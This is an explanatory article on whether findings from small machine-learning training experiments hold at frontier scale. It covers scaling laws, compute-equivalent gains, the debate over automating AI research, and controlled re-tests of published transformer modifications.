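# Whether findings from small machine-learning experiments hold at frontier scale

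## Small experiments, frontier runs and what it means for a finding to transfer

A finding from training small machine-learning models transfers across scale when it also holds for much larger ones. (Transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model on a new task, is a different subject.) Researchers first test most ideas for improving large language models on small models, because a training run at the largest size can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a small run can cost less than a dollar. They still disagree about how often the findings from small models hold at the largest scale.

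Frontier scale means the size of the largest training runs at a given time, measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. A small-scale experiment is a run that uses far less compute, typically on a model with between 4 million and 3 billion parameters.

### What a training run involves

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives the token that actually came next.

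The loss is the model's average error on this task, measured on text held out from training. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that typically gives the correct token a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.3. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is 10, as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

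Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step) and the batch size (how much text goes into one step). The architecture is the layout of the computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a 2017 design that stacks many similar layers. An architecture change alters part of that design, such as how the model encodes word positions or where the normalization layers go, which rescale the numbers flowing through the network to keep them in a workable range.

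To find out whether a component is worth including, researchers run an ablation, in which they change or remove it and hold the rest fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) varied a small transformer's activation function, position encoding, normalization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer one at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss.

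Two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models because the starting weights and the order of the training text are random. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices. To measure the effect, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Scores also vary within a single run. Over the last 30 saved versions of a 1B model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, moved within a range of 1.7 percentage points. The noise floor is the amount by which a result varies when only the seed changes, and a one-point gain on ARC Challenge from a single pair of 1B runs could easily lie below it. Such a gain will often vanish in a larger run because it was due to chance, not because the scale changed.

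### How far apart the costs are

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts it at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, but warns that these numbers rely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. The FLOP estimate dates from September 2025 at the latest, because *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened that month, cites it. A year later Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and it gives no larger figure for any closed model of 2026. But developers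 of closed models mostly keep their training compute secret, so there may well have been larger runs.

A five-minute run on one H100 uses a twelfth of a GPU-hour, so Grok 4 took about three billion times as much GPU time. The gap is somewhat wider when measured in operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a chip of this class and assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of it. At those speeds, a five-minute run performs between 4×10¹⁶ and 1×10¹⁷ FLOP. The Grok 4 estimate is five to eleven billion times larger.

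Training compute climbs steeply with model size because a larger model should also be trained on more text. Each parameter takes about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which computes the optimizer's corrections, so training a model with *p* parameters on *d* tokens takes close to 6*pd* operations. A model ten times larger would take ten times the compute on the same text, but that would be a poor use of money. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Ten times the parameters then means ten times the tokens and a hundred times the compute, so compute grows with the square of model size.

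Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, use this rule to price their experiments against a single run at 1 billion parameters:

| Model size (parameters) | How many times smaller than 1B | Runs for the price of one 1B run |
|---|---|---|
| 134M | 8 | 64 |
| 34M | 32 | 1,024 |
| 4M | 256 | 65,536 |

The 4M model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so a university group can train hundreds of variants of it. Even the 1B model takes only about 2×10²⁰ FLOP to train at the 32 tokens per parameter that Lourie and colleagues use, and Grok 4 took some 2.6 million times as much.

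### A formula for loss and a unit for gains

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. The most widely used form is

L(p, d) = e + a/pⁱ + b/dᵏ

Here *e* is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not fully predictable. The term a/pⁱ is the penalty for having a finite model, and b/dᵏ is the penalty for having finite data. The constants *a* and *b* set how large these penalties are, and the exponents *i* and *k* set how quickly they shrink as *p* and *d* grow. The formula describes the best loss attainable at each size, so it assumes well-chosen hyperparameters.

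With a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The best split is the one at which shifting a little compute either way gains nothing, and a line of calculus puts it where i·a/pⁱ = k·b/dᵏ. If *i* equals *k*, parameters and tokens should grow in step, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. Substituting the best split back into the formula gives

L − e ∝ c^(−ik/(i+k))

where *c* is compute. The power on the right is the scaling exponent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *i* and *k* are both 0.3. The exponent is then 0.15, and halving the part of the loss above *e* takes about a hundred times more compute. (Whether a law fitted to small models can be trusted far beyond them is a separate problem.)

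This flatness makes raw differences in loss hard to interpret, because a drop that looks trivial may be equivalent to doubling the training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore introduced the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), at first for improvements added after training. They look for a larger model without the improvement that performs about as well as the smaller model with it, then compare the compute used to train each. If the old method needs 2×10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 1×10²⁰, the gain is 2×.

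Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from a new method as a function of scale. For an old method A and a new method A′, they define the gain f(C) so that A′ with compute C/f(C) matches A with compute C. The same method could therefore have a gain of 2× at one compute budget and 10× at another.

### Six things that can transfer

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a precise version of the question. Call everything controllable about a training run its recipe, ψ. The effect of a change *a* on an outcome *y* is

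τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for that recipe. A small experiment measures τ for a scaled-down recipe ψ′, and the researcher wants it for the full-sized ψ. König and colleagues class the gap between the two as a matter of external validity, a term from the social sciences for whether a result holds outside the setting of the study. A controlled small experiment can establish that the change caused the improvement at its own size, and enough repeat runs can lift the result above the noise. Neither does anything for external validity. As they point out, only further experiments at a larger scale can check it.

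Researchers can define agreement between the small and large results in at least six ways, though, depending on what they want to know.

At a minimum, a small experiment should show whether a change helps or hurts. *Canon layers* are small added components that mix information between neighbouring tokens. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), their benefit was barely detectable in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but at 8 billion parameters they reduced the training tokens that transformers needed by about 30%. A researcher who tested only the 1.3B models could reasonably have dropped the idea.

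Often the decision is between several candidates, so their ranking matters. Heineman and colleagues measure whether small models reproduce the ranking found with large ones, using what they call decision accuracy. This is the share of pairs of candidates that come out in the same order at both model sizes. For example, 25 ways of composing the training data make 300 pairs. If small and large models trained on each give the same order in 240 of those pairs, decision accuracy is 80%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

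A method can still help at larger scale, and rank the same against its alternatives, even though the size of its gain changes greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it displaced, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Both figures come from models of under 30 million parameters. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies improvements as compute-dependent or compute-independent by comparing each new method with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and again at higher levels.

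A training run is stable if it makes steady progress to the end without its loss spiking or diverging. The original transformer placed its normalization layers after each block's main computation, and Lourie and colleagues describe how delicate this made training. Researchers later moved these layers in front. The newer placement helps most in deep models, so a shallow test model can train without trouble using the original placement even though a deeper one might not.

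König and colleagues note that the best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so the best value found in a search at 4M parameters will probably be too high for a model thousands of times larger. A rule for adjusting a hyperparameter might transfer even when its best value does not. Maximal update parametrization (muP), one such set of rules, scales the starting weights and learning rates with the network's width so that the best settings stay the same.

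The last possibility is predicting the absolute performance of a model that nobody has trained yet. König and colleagues cite the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousand times less compute.

A finding can transfer in one of these senses but not in another. A forecast may be too optimistic by the same amount for two designs and still rank them correctly. A good architecture change may look harmful in a large run only because the learning rate was carried over unadjusted from a small one. In that case, the sign of the effect fails to transfer because the learning rate does not transfer. So two researchers who report opposite answers on whether small experiments transfer may have measured different things.

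### Where the compute goes

The question of transfer matters more because companies appear to spend most of their research budget on work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute, MiniMax $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, so the pattern holds across a wide range of budgets.

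These numbers are uncertain, however. The OpenAI total comes from investor documents that included a projection for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess that the company spreads its research compute costs over two years. The money outside the final runs also paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, and spending overstates the experiments' share of the computation actually done, because experiments leave GPUs idle more often than a final run does. Still, these problems seem unlikely to raise the final runs' share from a tenth to a majority. The research compute budget has also kept growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, in a year when its total capacity roughly quadrupled.

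Denain and Wu suggest that firms at the frontier spend heavily to find out which ideas work at scale. This spending does not prove that companies distrust small experiments, because the totals do not show how large the individual experiments were. A company testing thousands of cheap ideas could have the same bill as one testing a few dozen expensive ones.

Anyone without such a budget can only run small experiments. An AI research agent with one GPU and five minutes per run could get through 288 runs in a day, far more than a person would have patience for, and would learn a lot about what helps in five-minute runs. How much of that would apply to building large models depends on which of the six kinds of transfer hold, and over how many orders of magnitude. If König and colleagues are right, the agent could not find that out from the 288 runs alone.

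## Three answers to whether small experiments are enough

Much of the public argument over transfer comes from people trying to forecast what will happen when AI systems take over AI research. Such systems would give a company an enormous amount of research labour but no more chips. That labour could get far more out of the existing chips if small experiments can identify the methods that matter at frontier scale. Otherwise, much of it would be idle until large runs finished. Henry Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, called whether small experiments are enough a crux in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a rapid series of algorithmic advances that would make AI systems much more capable without new hardware.

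Some people think nothing can replace large runs. Others think small experiments are enough if researchers do them carefully. A middle position, close to how people at AI companies describe their own practice, is that the answer depends on the idea being tested, so each idea should pass tests at increasing sizes.

### Large runs are indispensable

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that researchers have long lists of ideas and the hard part is deciding which to pursue. They try an idea at several sizes and extrapolate from the results, he said, but they never know whether the trend will hold. He warned that "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales". He agreed with Patel that behind every smooth curve in a published report are many runs that started well and then went flat. A team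 that does all its research on small runs, he said, may end up pursuing methods that don't scale, so it has to keep doing big runs as well. A commenter quotes the interview at length under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025).

Douglas was mainly describing false positives, ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Josephson is more concerned with the reverse. He manages research at XLab, a University of Chicago group, and his team wrote *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. He calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at low compute and gives a substantial benefit only at high compute. He puts the transformer in this class and estimates its gain at 10 to 50× at large scale. In his team's test, three improvements he classes as compute-independent together gave about 3.5×. He guesses that compute-dependent advances account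 for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. If that is right, researchers who rely on small experiments are most likely to reject the most valuable ideas. He acknowledges that his evidence is thin, since the team ran its experiments at a single size, 165 million parameters, and relied on the literature for the rest of the classification.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, explains why such ideas are easier to find with more compute. A new method has to beat a baseline that other people have already tuned well, so a modest gain is easy to miss. A gain that grows with compute stands out more at each larger size. If nobody had ever discovered the transformer, someone who tried a badly implemented one in 2026 might find it only 100 times more efficient than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but would almost certainly still notice. Large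 compute therefore partly replaces research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. A researcher limited to small runs needs more taste and gets weaker evidence from which to develop it.

Small experiments can also mislead because companies add new ideas to models that already contain others. The commenter who quoted Douglas wrote that researchers have published plenty of ideas that looked promising on small budgets but gave nothing, or did harm, at larger scales "when combined with their existing stuff". Gundlach and colleagues found a similar problem without changing scale. As Forethought recounts, they tested a set of transformer improvements whose separate gains multiply to 3.5×, but the combined gain was 1.3×. A small experiment could in principle include the whole recipe, but ten optional changes make 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody knows in advance which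 interactions depend on size.

The most developed case for large runs came from the argument under the *Slow corporations* post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post, by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, compares three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute. SlowCorp has 800 ordinary researchers and one week. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year. AutomatedCorp, which represents a company staffed by fast AI researchers, has 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, argues that they should then expect AutomatedCorp to achieve correspondingly more, and his best guess is a speed-up of about 20×.

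Greenblatt doubts the obvious objection that extra labour does little without extra compute. His reason is that the AI industry's compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and progress did not depend on keeping the ratio of labour to compute within a narrow range.

A commenter replied that he had identified the wrong scarce input. The commenter argued that research is limited by the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, and that this number did not grow. Suppose a company's research budget equals ten of its largest runs. It can run ten experiments at full size, or a thousand at a hundredth of that size. If the budget and the largest run both grow a thousandfold, both numbers stay the same.

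Greenblatt found it implausible that researchers would learn so little from experiments well below the frontier but still large in absolute terms. The commenter asked whether anyone could have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers), tool use or reasoning models by running lots of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Those models may not be smart enough to learn any of it, in which case the experiments have "0 signal". Reinforcement learning, for example, strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded, so it has almost nothing to strengthen in a model that almost never succeeds.

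The commenter was trying to state the compute-bottleneck view precisely, and complained that its actual defenders had only stated it vaguely. Greenblatt replied that the strong form would make all algorithmic progress to date irrelevant to models 10 to 100 times larger than today's, yet people still use transformers. Another participant answered with a weaker claim that seems much easier to defend, that old gains do accumulate but each new one takes more resources to find.

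### Small experiments suffice if researchers do them properly

Lourie and colleagues think the pessimists are wrong that small-scale conclusions don't transfer. They attribute this misconception to small models being far more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones. If a researcher compares two methods at 4M parameters and tries only a handful of settings for each, the result will depend heavily on which method happened to get the better settings. The ranking may flip at a larger size, where many more settings work reasonably well. The researcher would then conclude that the finding failed to transfer, even though the 4M experiment never established which method was better.

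The gains are often small enough for this to matter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written, in a passage Josephson quotes, that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2× in compute, sometimes 2× and once in a while 10×. With the illustrative scaling exponent of 0.15 used earlier, a 1.2× gain lowers the reducible part of the loss by less than 3%, which a poorly chosen learning rate could easily hide.

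Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend searching a model's hyperparameters exhaustively at small sizes, then carrying the better method up to sizes where tuning is easier. In their experiments at small sizes, an accurate scaling law appeared only with 256 configurations per size. They limit their claim to changes to the model with the training data held fixed, and they warn against picking a winner by extending two fitted curves far beyond the data. They defend small experiments as a guide to whether a change helps and which of two designs is better, and much less as a way to forecast the loss of a very large model.

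Greenblatt defends small experiments on other grounds in a long LessWrong comment on Josephson's post. He thinks Josephson should have asked whether researchers can use mostly small experiments to find improvements that work at large scale. An improvement doesn't have to work equally well at both scales for this, he argues, because researchers can account for a gain that varies with size in a regular way. He even says that careful science could in principle predict a big gain at large scale from a minimal or negative one at small scale.

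Suppose, for example, that a method's compute-equivalent gain is 0.8× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.0× at 10¹⁹ and 1.25× at 10²⁰. At the smallest size, the method is worse than the baseline. But every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.25, and if that continued to 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain would be almost 5×. The example also illustrates Douglas's fear. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 1.25 beyond the last measurement, the gain at 10²⁶ would be about 2.2×, and if the gain stopped growing, it would stay at 1.25×. With ordinary noise, three small runs might not be enough to distinguish these cases.

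Greenblatt contradicts Josephson's claim that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". The three largest that Josephson's team identified were the transformer, mixture-of-experts (a design that sends each token through only part of the network) and multi-query attention (a variant of the transformer's attention that uses less memory). According to Greenblatt, researchers developed all three with runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about an hour on one H100.

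He especially criticizes the treatment of multi-query attention. The XLab team found that it did not improve loss in a small model and took this as a sign of compute-dependence. But its purpose is to make a trained model cheaper to run, not to improve loss, and a researcher can work out the saving for a large model from first principles. So a method may matter only at large scale and still have predictable effects there.

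Greenblatt concedes that these examples favor his case, since big single advances are probably the easiest to spot in small runs. He also says it is "quite plausible" that the algorithmic secrets companies hold today are much less predictable. The remaining questions are how predictable large-scale gains are and whether researchers can tell in advance which ones will be predictable. His more modest position is better than the one the opening of his comment suggests.

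Other participants in that thread discussed whether the claim held for whole models. One pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. Another, who considered the very large 2025 model GPT-4.5 a failure, asked whether OpenAI had also known how that model would turn out. Someone replied with a rumour that GPT-4.5 had reached a good pretraining loss but performed badly on actual tasks. If so, OpenAI may have predicted the loss correctly but misjudged the capabilities that would come with it. Nobody in the thread had evidence either way.

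The "0 signal" objection also has a possible answer, although Greenblatt and Lifland did not offer it as one. They assume that by the time AutomatedCorp exists, 100 H100s could train a model roughly as good as GPT-4 in a week. A model must be capable enough before it can learn from human feedback, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that point. An experiment can therefore use little compute and still involve a capable model. This doesn't help with phenomena that appear only in models more capable than today's.

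### It depends on the finding, so ideas climb a ladder

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews on this question with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the time experiments take to run would be the main remaining limit on progress.

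Researchers interviewed for the report said that small experiments were already standard and were usually limited more by the time needed to write code than by compute, so faster coding would allow many more. One researcher cautioned that this would be of little use if the results did not carry over to larger scales. Generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to spot the fakes, may fail at small scale but work with more compute. RLHF may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. The report adds that choosing the smallest scale that is still informative could avoid part of the problem.

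The interviewers also asked how much faster experiments would go if the AI researchers moved them to smaller scales wherever possible. For comparison, they asked about eliminating bugs and designing experiments better.

| Researcher | Smaller scale wherever possible | No bugs | Better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% faster | 30% faster | 15% faster |
| 2 | More than fixing all bugs | 1.5–2× | Less than fixing all bugs |
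| 3 | 10× | 2–5× | 2–4× |
| 4 | "massively speeds things up" | 2–5× | 2–5× |
| 5 | 15–20% faster | 5% faster | 10–15% faster |

The answers range from 5% to tenfold, partly because Researchers 3 and 4 expected large gains from nearly everything. Researchers 2, 3 and 5 all rated smaller experiments above removing bugs, Researcher 4 probably did too, and only Researcher 1 rated them lower. So the researchers mostly agree that moving to smaller scales is a good use of extra labour, but disagree about how much extra labour can achieve.

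These interviews are weak evidence about whether small-scale results hold at frontier scale. Nobody asked the five interviewees what share of small-scale findings hold up, and Forethought warns that they came through its authors' professional networks and probably over-represent people who expect fast progress.

If some findings transfer and others don't, the sensible response is a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size that an idea must pass before it goes into the largest run. Douglas described his work this way, as a cycle of proposing an idea, testing it at different sizes and working out what went wrong. A ladder can test many ideas with less compute than the final run. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, each with one ten-thousandth of the compute of its final run, and nine in ten fail. It tests the surviving 100 at a thousandth, the ten that pass at a hundredth and the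 last one at a tenth. Each step uses a tenth of the final run's compute, so the whole search uses 40% of it.

A company that drops every idea showing no gain in its smallest experiments will also drop the ideas that only help large models. It can keep some of them by looking at how the gain changes as experiments get larger, but then it is extrapolating again. Douglas said that in practice researchers guess from the trend lines and their intuition.

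Many of the disagreements are therefore about how large the smallest useful experiment must be. The commenter who quoted Douglas admitted to having no inside knowledge, but guessed that companies typically validate new training algorithms using at least a hundredth of the final run's compute. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, a test using a hundredth of its training compute would cost about $5 million.

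Josephson would accept much smaller experiments. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs are truly frontier-scale. Josephson called this a fair point and replied that "mid-scale" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s probably give enough signal to pick out even compute-dependent ideas. A hundred H100s running for a week use 16,800 GPU-hours, which is about 1/15,000 of what Grok 4 used and 200,000 times what a five-minute run on one chip uses. This puts him close to the people who favour a ladder, and not very far from Greenblatt.

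### What an agent could learn from its own runs

If large runs are indispensable, more small runs would not show the AI agent with one GPU and five minutes per run which of its findings hold for large models. They would also teach it nothing about techniques that need a capable model. For either, it would need a share of a company's large experiments.

If careful small experiments suffice, the same agent is in a good position, because it can routinely run the searches that Lourie and colleagues recommend, which take hundreds of runs per comparison and would be tedious for a person. The agent would benefit most from learning to tune both sides of a comparison equally hard, repeat runs with new seeds, and measure a gain at several model sizes. It could also practise prediction by forecasting a result at 134M parameters from runs at 4M and then checking. The check would take about a thousand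 times as much compute as one 4M run, but training Grok 4 took about eight orders of magnitude more compute than training the 134M model would.

Under the ladder view, the agent would most need a record of which ideas worked at smaller scales but failed at larger ones. Companies have such records, but outsiders see mainly the successes, because published graphs leave out the curves that tailed off. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI researchers to have better information than people do, and perhaps "better-calibrated intuitions", about what to try at large scale. They could get these only from examples of both successes and failures.

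### Where the views make different predictions

1. When someone re-tests published architecture changes with the same code, data and tuning effort, how many still help? Lourie and colleagues' argument suggests that many apparent failures of transfer were bad comparisons from the start. Douglas's experience suggests that some ideas really do help small models and hurt large ones.
2. When a method's benefit changes with model size, does it follow a trend that small runs can detect, as Greenblatt expects, or does it appear only past some threshold?
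3. Can a rule carry the learning rate and other settings from a small model to a large one, and do the instabilities of large runs show up in small ones?
4. How far past the largest test run does a fitted scaling law remain accurate enough to say which of two methods will win?
5. Does a lower loss bring better capabilities, and can small models pick training data for large ones? Lourie and colleagues doubt that their method works once the data changes.
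6. How much compute did researchers actually use to find the methods that frontier models now rely on, and would less have been enough?
7. When AI agents draw conclusions from cheap training runs, do those conclusions hold for larger models?

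## Do architecture changes survive controlled re-testing?

Researchers have published many changes to the transformer, usually with an experiment in which the change improved the model, but few of these changes ended up in widely used models. One possible reason is that the changes helped small models but not large ones. Another is that the original experiments were too weak to show that the changes helped even small models.

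Re-testing can distinguish these explanations. Someone other than the inventor runs the old and new methods with the same code, data and compute, at roughly the size of the original experiment. If the gain disappears at that size, scale did not cause the loss. If it survives, the next step is to test the new method in a larger model.

### Old designs with proper tuning

Weak comparisons were a problem before transformers became standard. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) re-tested two recurrent networks that had beaten the LSTM in published results: the recurrent highway network, and a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. On Penn Treebank, a small standard dataset, the published perplexities (lower is better) for models of 24 to 28 million parameters were 69.0 for the LSTM, 65.4 for the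 highway network and 64.0 for the searched design. They gave all three the same parameter budget and used an automatic tuner to choose each one's learning rate and regularization, which took about 1,500 trials for a typical LSTM. At 24 million parameters, the LSTM then scored 58.3, the searched design 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. Changing the seed moved a score by about 0.4, and they treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The highway network gained least from tuning, probably because its inventors had already tuned it. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, Merity and colleagues (2017) independently found that a well-tuned plain LSTM could beat more complex designs.

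The ranking flipped here with no change in scale, as Lourie and colleagues would expect. But a fair comparison on a small dataset didn't guarantee success on larger ones. A year later, Merity's group wrote in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) that earlier attempts to use these tuned LSTMs for larger-scale word-level modelling had not succeeded.

### More than forty changes in one codebase

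Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), mostly at Google, ran a similar test of published transformer changes in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They reimplemented more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase. Their baseline was an encoder-decoder like Google's T5, with one stack of layers to read the input and another to write the output. It had 223 million parameters, about the size of T5-base.

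They pretrained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text and recorded its loss. Then they fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. Wherever they could, they matched either the parameter count or the number of operations to the baseline, and with few exceptions they kept the hyperparameters fixed. To measure noise, they ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for every variant.

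Of the 51 variants in their main results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, and only six of those also beat it on all three fine-tuning tasks and on translation. Three of the six (GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU) are gated activation functions, which let one learned transformation of the input control how much of another gets through. A fourth is RMS normalization, a simpler form of layer normalization that also sped up training. The remaining two are mixture-of-experts designs, which have three to five times the baseline's parameters but use only slightly more operations.

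Some of these gains were far larger than the noise. After an eighth of training, SwiGLU had a loss of 2.127, compared with 2.182 for the baseline, whose standard deviation across seeds was 0.005. Others were no larger than the noise. Untying the embeddings, which gives the model separate word tables for reading and writing, lowered the final loss by 0.004.

Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the changes that helped were minor, added parameters or running time, or had been invented in the codebase used for the re-test. Scale doesn't easily explain the last pattern, because every variant was about the same size. The pattern suggests that a method's success depended on details of the surrounding code, such as the initialization or the optimizer, that its inventors had tuned to suit the method, perhaps without noticing.

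They considered five explanations for why so little helped:

1. Their codebase might have been peculiar. They thought this unlikely, because one of the transformer's inventors had created it and others had used it to set records.
2. Their tasks might have been unrepresentative, but they covered most of what people then used transformers for in language processing.
3. Fixed hyperparameters might have handicapped the new methods. They replied that a few methods should then have got lucky, and that a truly useful change should work without special tuning.
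4. They might have implemented some methods wrongly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was right.
5. Changes to the transformer may often fail to transfer across implementations and applications.

They favoured the fifth explanation, but it mostly restates the result. None of their explanations involves model size, and they trained their models at only one size, so their study is evidence about weak or fragile findings, not about scale.

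Narang and colleagues tested the third explanation on one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Its inventors had reported better results than the standard transformer. With the shared settings, it reached a loss of 2.40 at the early checkpoint, well above the baseline's 2.182. Of the 25 other configurations they tried, only two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265.

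That result can support either side. The tuned model never caught up, but 25 attempts closed about 60% of the gap. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 configurations per size before their small-scale results became reliable, so 25 may have been too few. The improvement came from cutting the number of repeats from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarging the model, which removes most of what made the design distinctive.

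Most changes failed to beat the baseline, but several of those were designed to save resources, so a higher loss alone doesn't mean they failed to replicate. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, finished with a loss of 1.918, compared with 1.838 for the baseline, but used about a sixth of the operations. Sharing one set of weights across all layers raised the loss to 2.164 but cut the parameters from 223 million to 65 million. Greenblatt made the same objection to judging multi-query attention by its loss.

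Narang and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a change try it in several unrelated codebases, test it on a wide range of applications, keep hyperparameters fixed as far as possible (or at least measure how sensitive the change is to them), and report the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs.

### Nineteen changes at 1.2 billion parameters

Two of the changes that passed re-testing in 2021, SwiGLU and RMS normalization, are now standard in open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral. Their adoption is evidence that a carefully tested gain at 223 million parameters can hold up in much larger models, though it isn't a controlled test at that size. New changes now have to beat a baseline that already includes both.

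Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer modifications. They tested 19, since their count of 20 includes the baseline. They trained each as a 1.2B-parameter model on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and initialization, and did not tune methods individually. Each run took about 16 hours on eight AI accelerators. They ranked the models by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, because loss alone would have hidden two of the worst failures.

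They trained the baseline with three seeds to estimate the noise between runs. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. They then divided each method's difference from that mean by the standard deviation, and called z-scores above 2 or below -2 nominally significant.

Six changes were nominally better than the baseline, six were nominally worse, and the other seven were too close to the baseline to judge either way. The table lists the six nominal gains and two combinations that scored slightly above the baseline, with their results in a later test at 3B. In attention, each token gathers information from earlier tokens, and softmax turns the raw attention scores into weights that add up to one.

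| Change | What it does | Gain at 1.2B (points) | z | Gain at 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | 0.93 | 4.47 | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes after the feed-forward step instead of before it | 0.67 | 3.19 | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that determine attention scores | 0.53 | 2.51 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes both before and after each step | 0.51 | 2.45 | 0.99 |
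| ReLU² | Replaces the gated activation with a squared one | 0.49 | 2.36 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Learns to mask out distracting tokens | 0.45 | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with a different gated activation | 0.34 | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | 0.23 | 1.11 | 1.18 |

The losses were much bigger than the gains. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which doesn't force the weights to add up to one, caused a loss of 16 points. Two other changes each caused a loss of about 6 points.

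### How many of the gains are real?

Six gains out of 19 attempts may be weaker evidence than they seem, because a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when a change does nothing. If all 19 changes were useless, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. This figure is approximate because it treats the tests as independent, although they share a baseline. A researcher who tests 19 ideas and publishes the best one will therefore often report a gain that isn't real.

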